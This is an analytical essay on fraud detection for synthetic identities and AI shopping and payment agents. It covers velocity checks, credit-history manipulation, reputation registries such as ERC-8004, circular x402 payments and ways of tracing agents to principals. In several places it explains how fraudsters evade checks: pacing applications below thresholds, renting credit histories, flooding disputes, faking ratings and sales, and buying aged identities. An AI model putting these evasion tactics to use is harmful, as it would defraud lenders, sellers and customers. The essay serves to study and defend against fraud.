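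Even a complete count catches only fraudsters who apply quickly. With a threshold of three applications a week, someone can send two a week from the same address, or 104 a year, without triggering an alarm. The New Jersey ring of 2013 would not have needed to go that fast. If it had spread its 25,000 cards evenly over 1,800 addresses and ten years, each address would have received about 0.027 cards a week, close to the 0.02 applications in the Poisson example. Refused applications would raise the count, but even with five applications for every card, the whole ring would have triggered only about one alarm every eleven days, and the bureau would have had about 200 false alarms in the same period.

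Fraudsters can also learn where a threshold lies. The Federal Reserve describes banks that automatically settle disputed charges below a certain amount because investigating them costs too much. Some fraudsters find out the amount and dispute charges just below it.

### The Bank Account Fraud dataset

Banks rarely publish applications, so most outside researchers have to test their methods on artificial data. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Bank Account Fraud dataset, generated from real online applications to a large consumer bank. Each of its six versions has a million applications covering eight months, with a monthly fraud rate between 0.85 and 1.5 percent. The fraud label covers both identity theft and invented people and does not distinguish between them.

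Several of the 30 features in the dataset are velocity measures. Three give the bank's average number of applications per hour over the past six hours, 24 hours and four weeks. Others count recent applications from the same zip code, or the different email addresses that applicants with the same date of birth have used in the past four weeks. The bank can detect a wave of applications from the bank-wide rates, but it can't tell from them who sent it.

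Jesus and colleagues score a model by the share of fraud it catches when it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants. They say banks and other clients often impose this limit because they may lose a customer with each false alarm. They tested a standard machine learning method, LightGBM, on both the bank's data and the generated data.

| Data used for training | Data used for testing | Fraud caught |
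|---|---|---|
| The bank's | The bank's | 75.4% |
| Generated | The bank's | 62.7% |
| Generated | Generated | 56.0% |
| The bank's | Generated | 37.2% |

The lower scores with generated data suggest that the generation process lost some signs of fraud, so the dataset is better for comparing methods than for predicting how much fraud a bank would catch.

The most accurate models also flagged honest applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of honest younger applicants. Fraud was twice as common in the older group, perhaps because banks offer older customers more credit, so fraudsters prefer to impersonate them. Many models treated the groups more equally in a version of the dataset with equal fraud rates. But a version in which one group's fraud rate was about five times the other's produced no more unfairness than the basic version, so the fraud rates are only part of the explanation.

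Another version simulates fraudsters who adapt. Two added features help identify fraud in the first six months, used for training, but not in the last two, used for testing. The models' performance fell sharply. A velocity threshold has the same weakness once fraudsters know what it is.

### Newer results on the same data

Researchers were still using the dataset in late 2026, but reported results still vary widely. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025) reports a model that caught 90.8 percent of fraud at the 5 percent limit. Most of the earlier results it reviews lie between 47 and 57 percent, though one study's results ranged from 25 to 75 percent depending on the version of the dataset. The 90.8 percent figure exceeds even the 75.4 percent that Jesus and colleagues achieved on the bank's own data. A jump this large is more credible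 as a result for one model and test setup than as a measure of what banks can now expect.

Two papers from November 2026 tried adding or selecting simple rules. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write rules for fraud that an existing detector missed. On seven tests with this dataset, the rules changed the detector's precision or recall by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On e-commerce data from a real company, they raised recall by 2.26 points.

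*Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) found only five usable rules in the dataset, all simple thresholds. Its selections from them caught less than 1 percent of the fraud and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.02 percent of honest applicants. A larger collection of rules might do better.

Jesus and colleagues made the Bank Account Fraud dataset with CTGAN, a program that learns the patterns in a table and generates new rows one at a time. This also limits what the dataset can show about velocity, because a program that generates each row separately cannot reproduce a burst of related transactions. Sajja tested CTGAN and three similar programs on other fraud data and found that none preserved how often velocity rules were triggered. The Bank Account Fraud dataset provides its velocity measures as ready-made columns,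 so researchers cannot recalculate them from the underlying events using a different time window. Some of the values are also impossible, such as a negative number of applications per hour.

### Fast agents and honest failures

Two rates matter for agents. The action rate is how often an existing agent does something, such as place an order, and the creation rate is how often new identities appear. Card rules mostly measure the action rate, and they work because people have limited time and attention. Four purchases in an hour is unusual for a person, but an agent buying data for a research project might make four in a second.

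PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* observes that agents operate continuously and retry efficiently, which fraud systems can mistake for a bot attack. Continuous operation also makes time of day uninformative. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists night-time activity as a warning sign because fraud was more common late at night in its data, but an agent that works around the clock would look suspicious for several hours every day.

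*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that make payments, gives the most detailed figures on retries. It simulates traffic using data that includes 1,068 real settlements. In the simulation, 20.3 percent of payments fail, and agents retry 70 percent of the failures. Only 35 percent of the retries reuse the code that marks them as the same payment, so the other 65 percent result in duplicate payments.

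These figures make one of Sajja's card rules useless for a busy agent. If an honest agent attempts 20 payments in an hour and each has a 20.3 percent chance of failing, there is about an 80 percent chance that more than two will fail and trigger the alarm, before counting any retries.

A fraud can also look like an honest retry. In one attack type in the test, a dishonest seller provokes an agent into paying repeatedly. Srivastava and Paul's detector caught every case by looking for duplicate charges, but it also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions where an agent paid twice with no attacker involved. Duplicate charges are worth catching either way, but they do not show whether anyone intended them.

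One class of attacks in the test consists of acting too fast. The detectors flagged 11 percent of these attacks and 6.5 percent of honest sessions. With only 37 attacks and a margin of error of 19 percentage points, the difference is not evidence that the detectors could tell these attacks from honest sessions. They did much better when an agent exceeded its spending limit, catching 90 percent of cases by comparing each agent's spending with its own usual level.

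An agent's own history could improve velocity checks in the same way, but Srivastava and Paul point out that a new agent has no history and a patient attacker can gradually change what counts as normal. An honest agent's behavior can also change quickly, for example when a shopping agent that has been idle for months joins a ticket sale. No one yet knows much about how agents normally behave. The simulation was based on real settlements from only six agents, one of which made 81.6 percent of the payments.

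False alarms are also expensive when payments are small. The median payment in the data was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. At that price, a reviewer has to let evidence accumulate before examining the agent as a whole. When the typical payment is above about 50 cents, the cost of reviews is no longer the main problem, so a ticket seller could afford to review individual orders.

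A website may still need to limit requests to keep its servers running. But these limits do little to stop someone from posing as many customers, because he can run more agents and have each one act slowly.

### Counting new identities

Creating identities at a high rate is still suspicious if honest parties seldom need many new ones at once. A fan needs only one customer account to buy tickets, however often the agent retries. The *Dual-Scale* paper makes a similar distinction for traffic as a whole. It separately measures how many transactions arrive and what share of the devices and accounts seen in the past week are new.

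In the earlier example, a sale has 950 honest agents and 50 that belong to one buyer. If 5 percent of honest customers normally have an account less than a week old, the seller should expect about 48 new accounts, give or take about seven. The buyer's 50 new accounts would stand out. But a famous band might attract so many newcomers that 20 to 40 percent of honest accounts are new, which is 190 to 380 accounts. The extra 50 would then fall within the uncertainty.

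The seller also has to count the right kind of identity. Under the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, every new chat gets its own ID, so a popular service would legitimately create thousands of IDs an hour. New customer accounts or new payment sources are more useful to count, because an ordinary customer seldom needs a second one.

A patient buyer could also get past this check by opening one account a day for the fifty days before the sale, so that only seven were new in the final week. A synthetic borrower has to keep making payments while waiting, but an unused customer account usually costs nothing to keep. The check would mainly stop people who decide to cheat at the last minute.

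### Counts per principal

Counting by principal instead of by agent would address much of this problem. The table compares an honest fan with a buyer evading the ticket limit.

| During the sale | A fan whose one agent tries 50 times before an order goes through | A buyer whose 50 agents each place one order |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per agent | 50 | 1 |
| Agents per principal | 1 | 50 |
| Completed orders per principal | 1 | 50 |

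A limit on attempts per agent would stop the fan but not the buyer. Limiting completed orders per principal would stop the buyer without blocking the fan, regardless of when the buyer created the agents.

Srivastava and Paul list a principal's total spending and its other agents as evidence a detector could use. They simulated this evidence, but none of their detectors used it, so its benefit is still untested. The count is only as reliable as the link between each agent and its principal, which someone has to verify.

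Normal rates differ between principals too. Fifty agents is a lot for one fan but few for a company that uses agents throughout its business. A fixed limit of four tickets avoids this problem because it applies to everyone, but a general alarm for unusual activity would need to compare each principal with similar ones or with its own past activity.

Counting one seller's customers would still miss activity spread across sellers, as in loan stacking. A person might take an afternoon to apply to twelve lenders, which gives a bureau time to warn the later ones, but an agent could apply to all twelve in the same second. The lenders could stop this only if each one recorded the application in a shared system and checked the current total before approving it.

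### Identifiers for trading algorithms

Stock markets have dealt with fast software for longer than online shops have. India now regulates small investors' use of it with both identifiers and a speed limit. The main text is *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from SEBI, the Indian market regulator. It covers algorithms that send orders through an API, which lets a customer's software communicate directly with a broker's.

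Each order of this kind must carry an identifier that the stock exchange provides. The exchange must approve an algorithm before a broker offers it, and must approve any later changes. It can use the identifier to stop one algorithm's orders. If users cannot see how an algorithm works, its provider must register it again whenever the logic changes. This resembles the Agent Name Service's rule for new versions of an agent, except that the exchange tests and monitors the algorithm instead of only recording what the operator declares.

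The broker answers for the companies that supply algorithms to its customers and is solely responsible for handling investors' complaints about them. It must also give each customer's connection its own key, so that it can trace an order to both the supplier and the investor.

According to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they exceed ten orders per second. Slower orders sent through an API still count as algorithmic and need a standard tag. The exchange uses speed to decide how much an investor has to disclose and doesn't treat it as proof of wrongdoing.

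The broker Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You* explains that orders are counted separately for each exchange and each calendar second. An investor could therefore send twenty orders within a fraction of a second without crossing the threshold, with ten at the end of one calendar second and ten at the start of the next. This gap matters less than a similar one in a lender's fraud check, because orders below the threshold still carry tags and the broker still knows the customer.

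The rules also allow for legitimate sharing and high-speed trading. An investor may share a registered algorithm with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not with other investors. Separately, SEBI penalizes traders who place many orders for each completed trade. Since April 6, 2026, those penalties have not applied to algorithmic orders from designated market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell so that others can trade, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi revises order-to-trade ratio framework for algo trading*. A high rate is normal for these firms because their work requires frequent orders.

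India's system was due to start on August 1, 2025, but SEBI (2025) postponed it twice because most brokers needed more time to change their systems. Starting January 5, 2026, SEBI barred brokers that had missed interim deadlines from taking on new retail customers for this service. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026.

The European Union's MiFID II market rules, which took effect in January 2018, take a similar approach. They require investment firms to give each trading algorithm a unique code and use it consistently. When a firm reports a trade to its regulator, it names the algorithm or employee responsible and identifies the client with a standard personal or company code. A regulator can therefore add up one client's trades across many firms, which no ticket seller can do for a buyer. The reports normally arrive by the end of the next working day, so they are more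 useful for investigating trades than for stopping orders.

The European rules also use message rates to decide which firms need closer supervision. A rate counts as high if it averages at least two messages a second for one financial instrument, or four for all instruments on a trading venue. Firms with high rates that also meet conditions about fast connections and automated decisions need authorization, even if they trade only with their own money, and must keep detailed records of their orders.

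Both systems depend on control over access. An order reaches the exchange through a broker or another approved member, and NSE rejects orders whose identification field is invalid. Online shops have no comparable control. A ticket seller could require a tag from every agent, but an operator could evade the rule by making the agent look like a person using a web browser. Payment networks could enforce such a rule more easily because a purchase has to pass through one of them.

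## Credit histories and agent reputations

A fraudster who applies slowly and never reuses an address still has to give the invented borrower a convincing past. An invented adult has only the records the fraudster arranged, without the decades of school, employment and government records that a real adult has. Lenders therefore check how far back a credit history goes, who supplied it and whether other kinds of records support it. Markets for AI agents now publish ratings and payment histories that could serve the same purpose, but those records cost far less to fake.

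### Signs in bureau and public records

A credit file that is unusually new for the applicant's age can suggest a synthetic identity. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 40-year-old with a six-month-old file. Real people usually appear in birth or driver's license records before they borrow, but synthetic borrowers often appear first at a credit bureau, because a loan application creates the file. LexisNexis found that the number of new identities first reported by a credit bureau rose by 800 percent in 2015, while the total number of new U.S. identities stayed fairly constant. The Federal Reserve gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may have started from a small base.

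Another sign can be a card with dozens of authorized users who have no surname or city in common, since they are probably not a family. Each of these signs also fits some honest people, such as recent immigrants with new credit files, so lenders look for several at once.

TransUnion went beyond credit files and checked suspected synthetic identities against public records. According to Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025), between 30 and 50 percent of them had no known relatives and no vehicle registrations, and identities with such gaps were up to seven times as likely to be synthetic. Many also had no voter or property records. TransUnion sells a fraud model that uses these signs, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

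A sign that increases the odds of an identity being synthetic sevenfold can still leave the probability low. Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data* reports TransUnion's estimate that 0.19 percent of accounts have a high risk of being synthetic. If that is the starting probability, the sign raises it to 1.3 percent, and nearly 99 of every 100 people with the sign are real.

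TransUnion says that 85.6 percent of its model's fraud predictions are correct. Raising the probability of fraud from 0.19 percent to 85.6 percent requires multiplying the odds by about 3,100, which would take more than four independent signs of that strength. Missing records are not independent, because someone who owns no car is also less likely to own a house. The model therefore presumably relies heavily on other evidence. The published figures don't include how many synthetic identities the model misses.

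None of the synthetic identities that TransUnion analyzed had an open bankruptcy, but most real people don't have one either. If 1 percent of real people had one, its absence would raise the odds that an identity was synthetic by only about 1 percent. An open bankruptcy is more useful as evidence that an identity is real, because a court and several creditors have usually examined a bankrupt person's affairs.

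Biometric Update also relays a claim that about 80 percent of customers whose debts lenders had written off scored as high-risk, despite passing a standard identity check. This can't be true of all written-off accounts, so the figure probably describes a selected group. If only 0.19 percent of accounts are high-risk and they make up 80 percent of write-offs, lenders are writing off at most 0.24 percent of their accounts, which is implausibly low for credit cards.

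### How fraudsters manufacture a history

Piggybacking adds an old account to a new credit file. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, trace the practice to a rule meant to help married women. Some wives could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts under the husband's name alone. Since 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorized user, and to consider its history when that spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report every authorized user without marking which ones are spouses, so a scoring formula cannot easily distinguish spouses from strangers. The user's file also shows the account's whole history, including the years before the user was added.

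In 2007, companies began selling this benefit. A customer paid a fee, and part of it went to a cardholder with a good credit record who added the customer's name to their account. The customer never received the card or its number.

The three Federal Reserve Board economists simulated the effect on 232,467 real credit records from 2003. They added to each record an imaginary card opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated each person's score, a percentile from 0 to 100.

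The average gain was 6.9 points. People with at most two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0, and those whose oldest account was under two years old gained 22.4 points. Half of the subprime borrowers with thin files moved into a better risk category. Only 7.9 percent of subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments moved up to the next category. A rented history helps borrowers with little credit history more than those with bad credit, so it suits a synthetic borrower. These gains are close to the maximum, because the economists gave the imaginary card an age and a limit that only one real card in ten exceeds.

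Scoring companies reacted in different ways. Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, gave authorized-user accounts less weight, but it does not publish how its formula distinguishes a relative from a paying stranger. VantageScore, a competitor, ignores these accounts. The Equifax Risk Score 3.0 does too, according to an Equifax statement on insideARM, a news site for the debt collection industry. *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) warned that FICO's change would particularly affect wives, since 61 percent of authorized users in a Credit.com study were women.

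Avery and colleagues tested the effect of excluding authorized-user accounts entirely by rebuilding their own scoring model without them. Authorized users' scores fell by only 0.30 points on average, and the model predicted defaults almost as well as before. But authorized users with thin files lost about five points. Piggybacking helps this group most, so excluding the accounts does the most harm to honest users with thin files.

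A lender's false report can do even more than piggybacking. The sham companies in the 2013 ring backdated the accounts they reported, so even the age of a credit file was unreliable.

Other histories accurately record payments, even though the borrower is invented. The Federal Reserve calls synthetic accounts "sleepers" while their payments are still normal. TransUnion reported a charge-off rate of under 30 percent for suspected accounts, which suggests that most were at this stage. Fraudsters can also add other invented people to a sleeper's cards as authorized users, so that one good record supports several false ones.

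On-time payments do little to distinguish synthetic customers from honest ones. If 95 percent of honest new customers and 99 percent of synthetic ones pay on time in their first year, a clean first year slightly raises the odds that a customer is synthetic.

### The cost of being new

Credit files are slow to build, but many online markets let anyone with a bad reputation switch to a new name for free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to analyze how this affects cooperation.

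In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. The table shows what a player receives.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

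If names are permanent, all players can cooperate, because someone who cheats gains 1 unit but the next partner will cheat them in return. If players can change names freely, a cheater takes a new one and looks like any other newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offense, but then one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who cheats the newcomer with probability q. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name can therefore expect to lose q × (2 − α) in the next round, compared with keeping a good name. The chance of still being in the game by then is 1 − α. With many players and no mistakes, cheating does not pay if

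(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

If α is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average, and q must be at least 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.9), or about 58.5 percent. Each time a newcomer pays dues, the newcomer loses 2 units and the established player gains only 1. This wastes about 0.53 units per player, out of the ten a player would collect in a lifetime of full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which people distrust newcomers. This distrust is therefore an unavoidable drawback of letting people take new names for free, even if most newcomers are honest.

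Newcomers to real markets face these dues in various forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send first. Lenders offer new borrowers low credit limits and charge them more interest.

An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues, but a single fee does not suit both rich and poor players. In one of the paper's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. If α is again 0.1, the fee must be about 111 units for a rich player to prefer keeping a good name to cheating and paying again. A poor player expects to earn only ten units in total, so would never join. Friedman and Resnick instead propose a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once, which makes dues unnecessary but requires someone to check who already has one.

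### When a bust-out pays

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a bust-out. Someone who plans to continue in business should cheat when

G > C,

where G is the one-time gain from cheating and C is the cost of growing a replacement identity, including income lost while the replacement is too new to trust. The cost of the current identity does not matter, because that money is gone either way.

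Auriemma's average charge-off of more than $15,000 gives a rough value for G in lending, although some of that amount may be interest and fees. If the fraudster pays $30 for personal details, $25 a month for a mailbox and $40 a month in interest and card fees, C comes to $1,590 over two years. Each bust-out would then bring in more than nine times the cost of the next identity.

The fraudster can also tolerate many failures. If lenders catch some of the identities before the bust-out, the average gain is $15,000 multiplied by the survival rate, which exceeds $1,590 as long as more than 10.6 percent of the identities survive.

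Waiting is not much of an obstacle either, because a fraudster can build many identities at once. If he starts one every week, he has 104 after two years, and from then on one matures each week. He spends about $6,900 a month and gains about $65,000.

Lenders can change the result by keeping G low. If a new customer's total credit is $500 for the first two years, a fraudster who busts out in that period loses money. Once the limits rise, G grows much faster than C, because a good record lets the fraudster borrow thousands of dollars more while a replacement identity still costs about $1,590. For an agent, C can be close to zero from the start.

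### How ERC-8004 records a reputation

ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum in January 2026, is the most widely measured attempt to give agents a public history. Registrations in blockchain markets had passed 550,000 by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes a way to limit how much money a client can lose by trusting an agent.

The standard has an identity registry and a reputation registry. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores ratings, each with a number and two labels that the reviewer chooses freely. A reviewer can also link to evidence, such as a payment record, but does not have to. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied up to May 2026.

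The original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorize a customer's rating when accepting a job. The current version lets any blockchain address rate an agent unless the address belongs to the agent's owner or an approved operator. The draft rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, but an operator could still have authorized its own fake customers and kept out honest critics.

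The registry does not calculate an official score. A business that consults it chooses which reviewers to count and receives the average of their ratings. The designers warn in the specification that an average of all reviewers is easy to manipulate, and they expect other companies to build services that judge the reviewers. It is therefore unfair to treat the raw average as the score they intended. But Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer ratings these services would need did not yet exist.

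The average itself is fragile. If ratings can go no higher than 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise an agent's average from m to a target t is

k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t),

rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with ten ratings and an average of 80 needs ten more to reach 90. On Base, submitting a rating costs about $0.0027, so the improvement costs less than three cents. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

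The registry accepts ratings from −10^38 to 10^38 rather than capping them at 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Honest reviewers also cause confusion, because some use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars as the rating.

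### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues measured how much of this record reflects real agents and real customers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
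| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are empty or duplicated. On Ethereum, 53 percent of the agents have no description file. Across the three blockchains, 98,702 agents have a usable description, but they share only 14,530 different texts. The 50 most common texts cover 77.3 percent of those agents. Some of this repetition may come from shared templates.

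A real customer may leave a rating without attaching evidence, so the researchers also looked for payments on Base. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers there had sent even one digital-dollar payment of the type x402 uses. The other 93.8 percent resemble borrowers who exist only in a credit bureau's files. They may have paid another way or used a free service, but nothing in the payment record supports their ratings.

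The figures for shared funding should be read with more caution. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money, directly or through other wallets, from the same source. They excluded funding from smart contracts, but cryptocurrency exchanges also pay out from ordinary wallets, so some flagged reviewers may have only an exchange in common. The reviewers' behavior is better evidence, because in the largest groups, reviewers with linked wallets went through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores with the same labels.

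Even that behavior doesn't always indicate an attempt to deceive. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the typical affected score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that a single address had supplied 65.8 percent of the ratings for the first 10,000 agents. Common labels in that dataset include "liveness", so some heavy reviewers could be automated services that check whether agents respond. Such a service can be useful, but the number of ratings it gives doesn't show how many customers were satisfied.

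The financial incentive to cheat is small, but it is large compared with the cost. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of one rating. That ratio overstates the profit, because a better score would not create all of the agent's income. But a fake rating would pay for itself if it increased those payments by about 0.4 percent.

### Age and the sale of old identities

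Judging agents by their age instead of their ratings would work badly on Ethereum, where the oldest registrations are among the least informative. The first 10,000 agents registered within 7.7 hours on January 29, 2026. Liu traced them to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4 percent of them. By the end of the study, 7,856 of these agents had no link to a description, and only 72 had a description that software could retrieve and read.

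Someone can register AI agents and leave them unused at no cost while they age, as a ticket buyer can with spare customer accounts. Requiring a minimum age would force a cheat to plan ahead, but it would not raise the cost of replacing an identity much, because he could register a thousand spares on the first day.

Someone who has not planned ahead could buy an old identity. Under Ethereum's current *ERC-8004* specification, each agent is a token that its owner can transfer. The agent keeps its number, so its ratings remain attached. The registry clears the agent's payment address when ownership changes, which keeps customers from paying the previous owner but does not show whether the new owner is reliable.

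Liu recorded 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. Of these transfers, 82.6 percent happened within about a day and a half of the first registration, so they are not evidence of a trade in old identities. Some may have been platforms handing agents to customers. The records show only that ownership can change easily, which would make such a trade possible once old identities were worth buying.

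A business could respond by counting an agent's age from its latest transfer. An owner could evade this by selling the private key to the wallet that holds the token, since that sale leaves no transfer on the blockchain. Companies have the same weakness, since dealers sell "shelf companies" registered years ago and never used.

One argument for allowing these sales comes from work by the economist Steven Tadelis, cited by Friedman and Resnick, on markets where people can sell their names. An owner who is about to leave has little reason to behave well unless a clean name will fetch a good price. For an agent, this incentive works only if the sale price is higher than the owner's gain from a final bust-out. It also doesn't protect customers from a buyer who wants the name in order to cheat.

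### Past volume

Payment records seem more reliable than ratings because money changed hands. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real payment or a verified task, and suggest giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. The requirement would exclude most of the ratings in the registries today, but Ling and colleagues' study of x402 suggests that fraudsters could meet it cheaply.

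Reproducing every payment on Base in that study would cost about $355,583 in blockchain fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. The facilitators pay those fees, so they can cost the payer nothing. If the same person controls the customer and the agent, the payment itself also costs him nothing, because he keeps the money. He can then attach genuine proof of payment to a dishonest rating.

A business that judged the operator lnpay by its sales would see $415,765, about 42 times the $10,000 that its funder put in, because the payments were circular. In four other groups, central wallets handled a total of $779,489, none of which reached anyone outside the group.

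These repeated payments make the total a poor guide to genuine trade. Ling and colleagues classify 54 percent of the $44.1 million in x402 payments on Base as certainly fictitious. They identify only $187,861 that came from payers with no detected link to the seller and went to a service in x402's public catalog. The true value of independent trade is between that figure and $20.3 million, the amount not classified as fictitious. Much of that $20.3 million may be real, but the payment record alone is not enough to determine how much.

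Sales volume is better evidence if every sale has a cost that the parties cannot recover. If a marketplace keeps 3 percent of each payment, faking $10,000 in sales costs $300. Limiting an agent with that history to $300 in unfinished prepaid orders would make the fake history unprofitable. The limit would also apply to an honest agent with the same sales, which is another form of the newcomer's dues. Refunding the fee as a reward for high volume would remove the protection.

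### Paid deposits

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats changes the bust-out condition to

G > C + p × D,

where D is the deposit and p is the chance of losing it. If a replacement identity is free and the marketplace catches 80 percent of cheats, a $1,000 gain requires a deposit of at least $1,250. An honest agent eventually gets the money back, so a deposit costs it less than an entry fee of the same size. At 5 percent interest, tying up $1,250 for a year costs $62.50.

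The deposit has to cover everything the agent could take at once. If an agent accepts fifty prepaid orders of $200 and disappears, it gains $10,000, and a deposit based on one order would barely reduce that. An operator could also show the same deposit to several marketplaces unless each one holds its own or they share a record of claims against it. Secured credit cards similarly require a deposit that normally covers the credit limit. The Federal Reserve lists secured credit use among the common characteristics of synthetic identities. Fraudsters pay the deposit because a good record on the card helps them get unsecured credit later.

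Deposits do little to show that agents belong to separate customers. In the ticket sale, a buyer with fifty agents could pay a $100 deposit for each and recover all $5,000 a week later. At 5 percent a year, the lost interest would be less than $5. The buyer would lose the deposits only if the seller had the right to keep them and could detect that one buyer controlled all fifty agents. A seller that could detect this would not need deposits to count its customers.

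### A life record for an agent

A car registration is useful evidence that a borrower exists because it has a purpose outside lending. The owner needs it to drive, and the office that issues it gains nothing if a loan is approved. An agent's ratings are not independent in this way, because their only purpose is to persuade people to trust the agent. An agent whose first record is in a reputation registry is like a borrower whose first record is at a credit bureau.

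The agent has few records from outside its market, but its principal may have many. A shopping company files tax returns, pays hosting bills and employs people who can confirm it exists. Its software may have a public release history that began before agents could make payments. Such records are harder to fake than ratings, especially when several organizations created them independently over several years. Copying the agent doesn't create more of these records, so fifty copies that point to the same tax records still belong to one company.

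A principal who wants to appear as fifty companies would need fifty sets of records. Registration papers alone would be cheap, so a business checking these companies would also have to look for employees, premises or unrelated customers. These checks are reasonable before a $50,000 contract but not before a $0.007 payment, the typical size in Srivastava and Paul's data. For small payments, it is cheaper to limit what a new agent can take and to ask its principal for a deposit. Someone still has to hold the deposit and decide, when a customer complains, whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

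## Who answers for the losses

After a bust-out, collectors find no debtor to pursue, and many lenders record the loss as ordinary bad debt. When the Federal Reserve examined the problem in 2019, lenders had no common definition of synthetic identity fraud, so two lenders could classify the same default differently.

How a bank classifies a loss affects its later losses. Suppose a fraud ring has ten invented customers at one bank, each with a $15,000 credit limit, and the first uses its full limit and stops paying. If the bank classifies the loss as fraud, its staff can search for accounts with the same address or phone number and freeze the other nine before they cost it up to $135,000. If it classifies the loss as bad debt, the other nine accounts stay open. The bank normally bears these losses, though it presumably recovers some of the money from honest customers through interest and fees.

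Some fraudsters also try to remove the default from the synthetic borrower's credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives banks and credit bureaus limited time to review a dispute, so these fraudsters send a bank more disputes than it can investigate. If nobody reviews a dispute in time, the default can stay off the report.

Identifying someone can prevent further losses even when it leads to no one who can pay. The bank in the example saved up to $135,000 by linking ten accounts, although nobody repaid the first debt. Identification helps a creditor recover money, however, only if the creditor can find the person and make them pay.

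### From an action to someone who can pay

A lender looks for one debtor, but a ticket seller that loses money to an AI agent has to trace the order to the agent, then to the operator, then to the principal, and finally to money it can recover through a court or a contract.

| Link | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action to agent | A signature on the request | Someone else used the key |
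| Agent to operator | A registration, domain or hosting account | The operator has sold the agent or closed the company that ran it |
| Operator to principal | A signed permission | The permission does not cover the action |
| Principal to money | An identity check and assets within reach | The principal is abroad, has no money or does not exist |

If each of the four links holds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain holds about 81 percent of the time. This estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a fraudster will look for the weakest link, so the strength of the others matters much less.

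Even a complete chain is useful only for losses worth pursuing. If p is the chance of recovering a loss L, and pursuing it costs K, the attempt pays when

p × L > K.

If trying to recover a loss costs $150, a seller who has lost $420 needs a better than 36 percent chance of success to justify the expense, while a lender who has lost $15,000 needs only a 1 percent chance. Nobody would spend that much to recover $0.007, the median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data on agents.

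On the open web, it is still hard to trace an agent to its operator. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that businesses have no shared way to prove who owns an agent or answers for it. DNSid, a proposed remedy, would tie each agent to an existing domain name. Its developer is a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and so has an interest in new uses for domains.

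### A signed permission from the principal

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that connects an agent to its principal. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The procedure for a concert fan would be:

1. **The fan logs in** to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms users' identities to other websites. The provider signs an ID token, a short digital statement about the fan.
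2. **The fan registers the agent** with the provider. An agent token carries its identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
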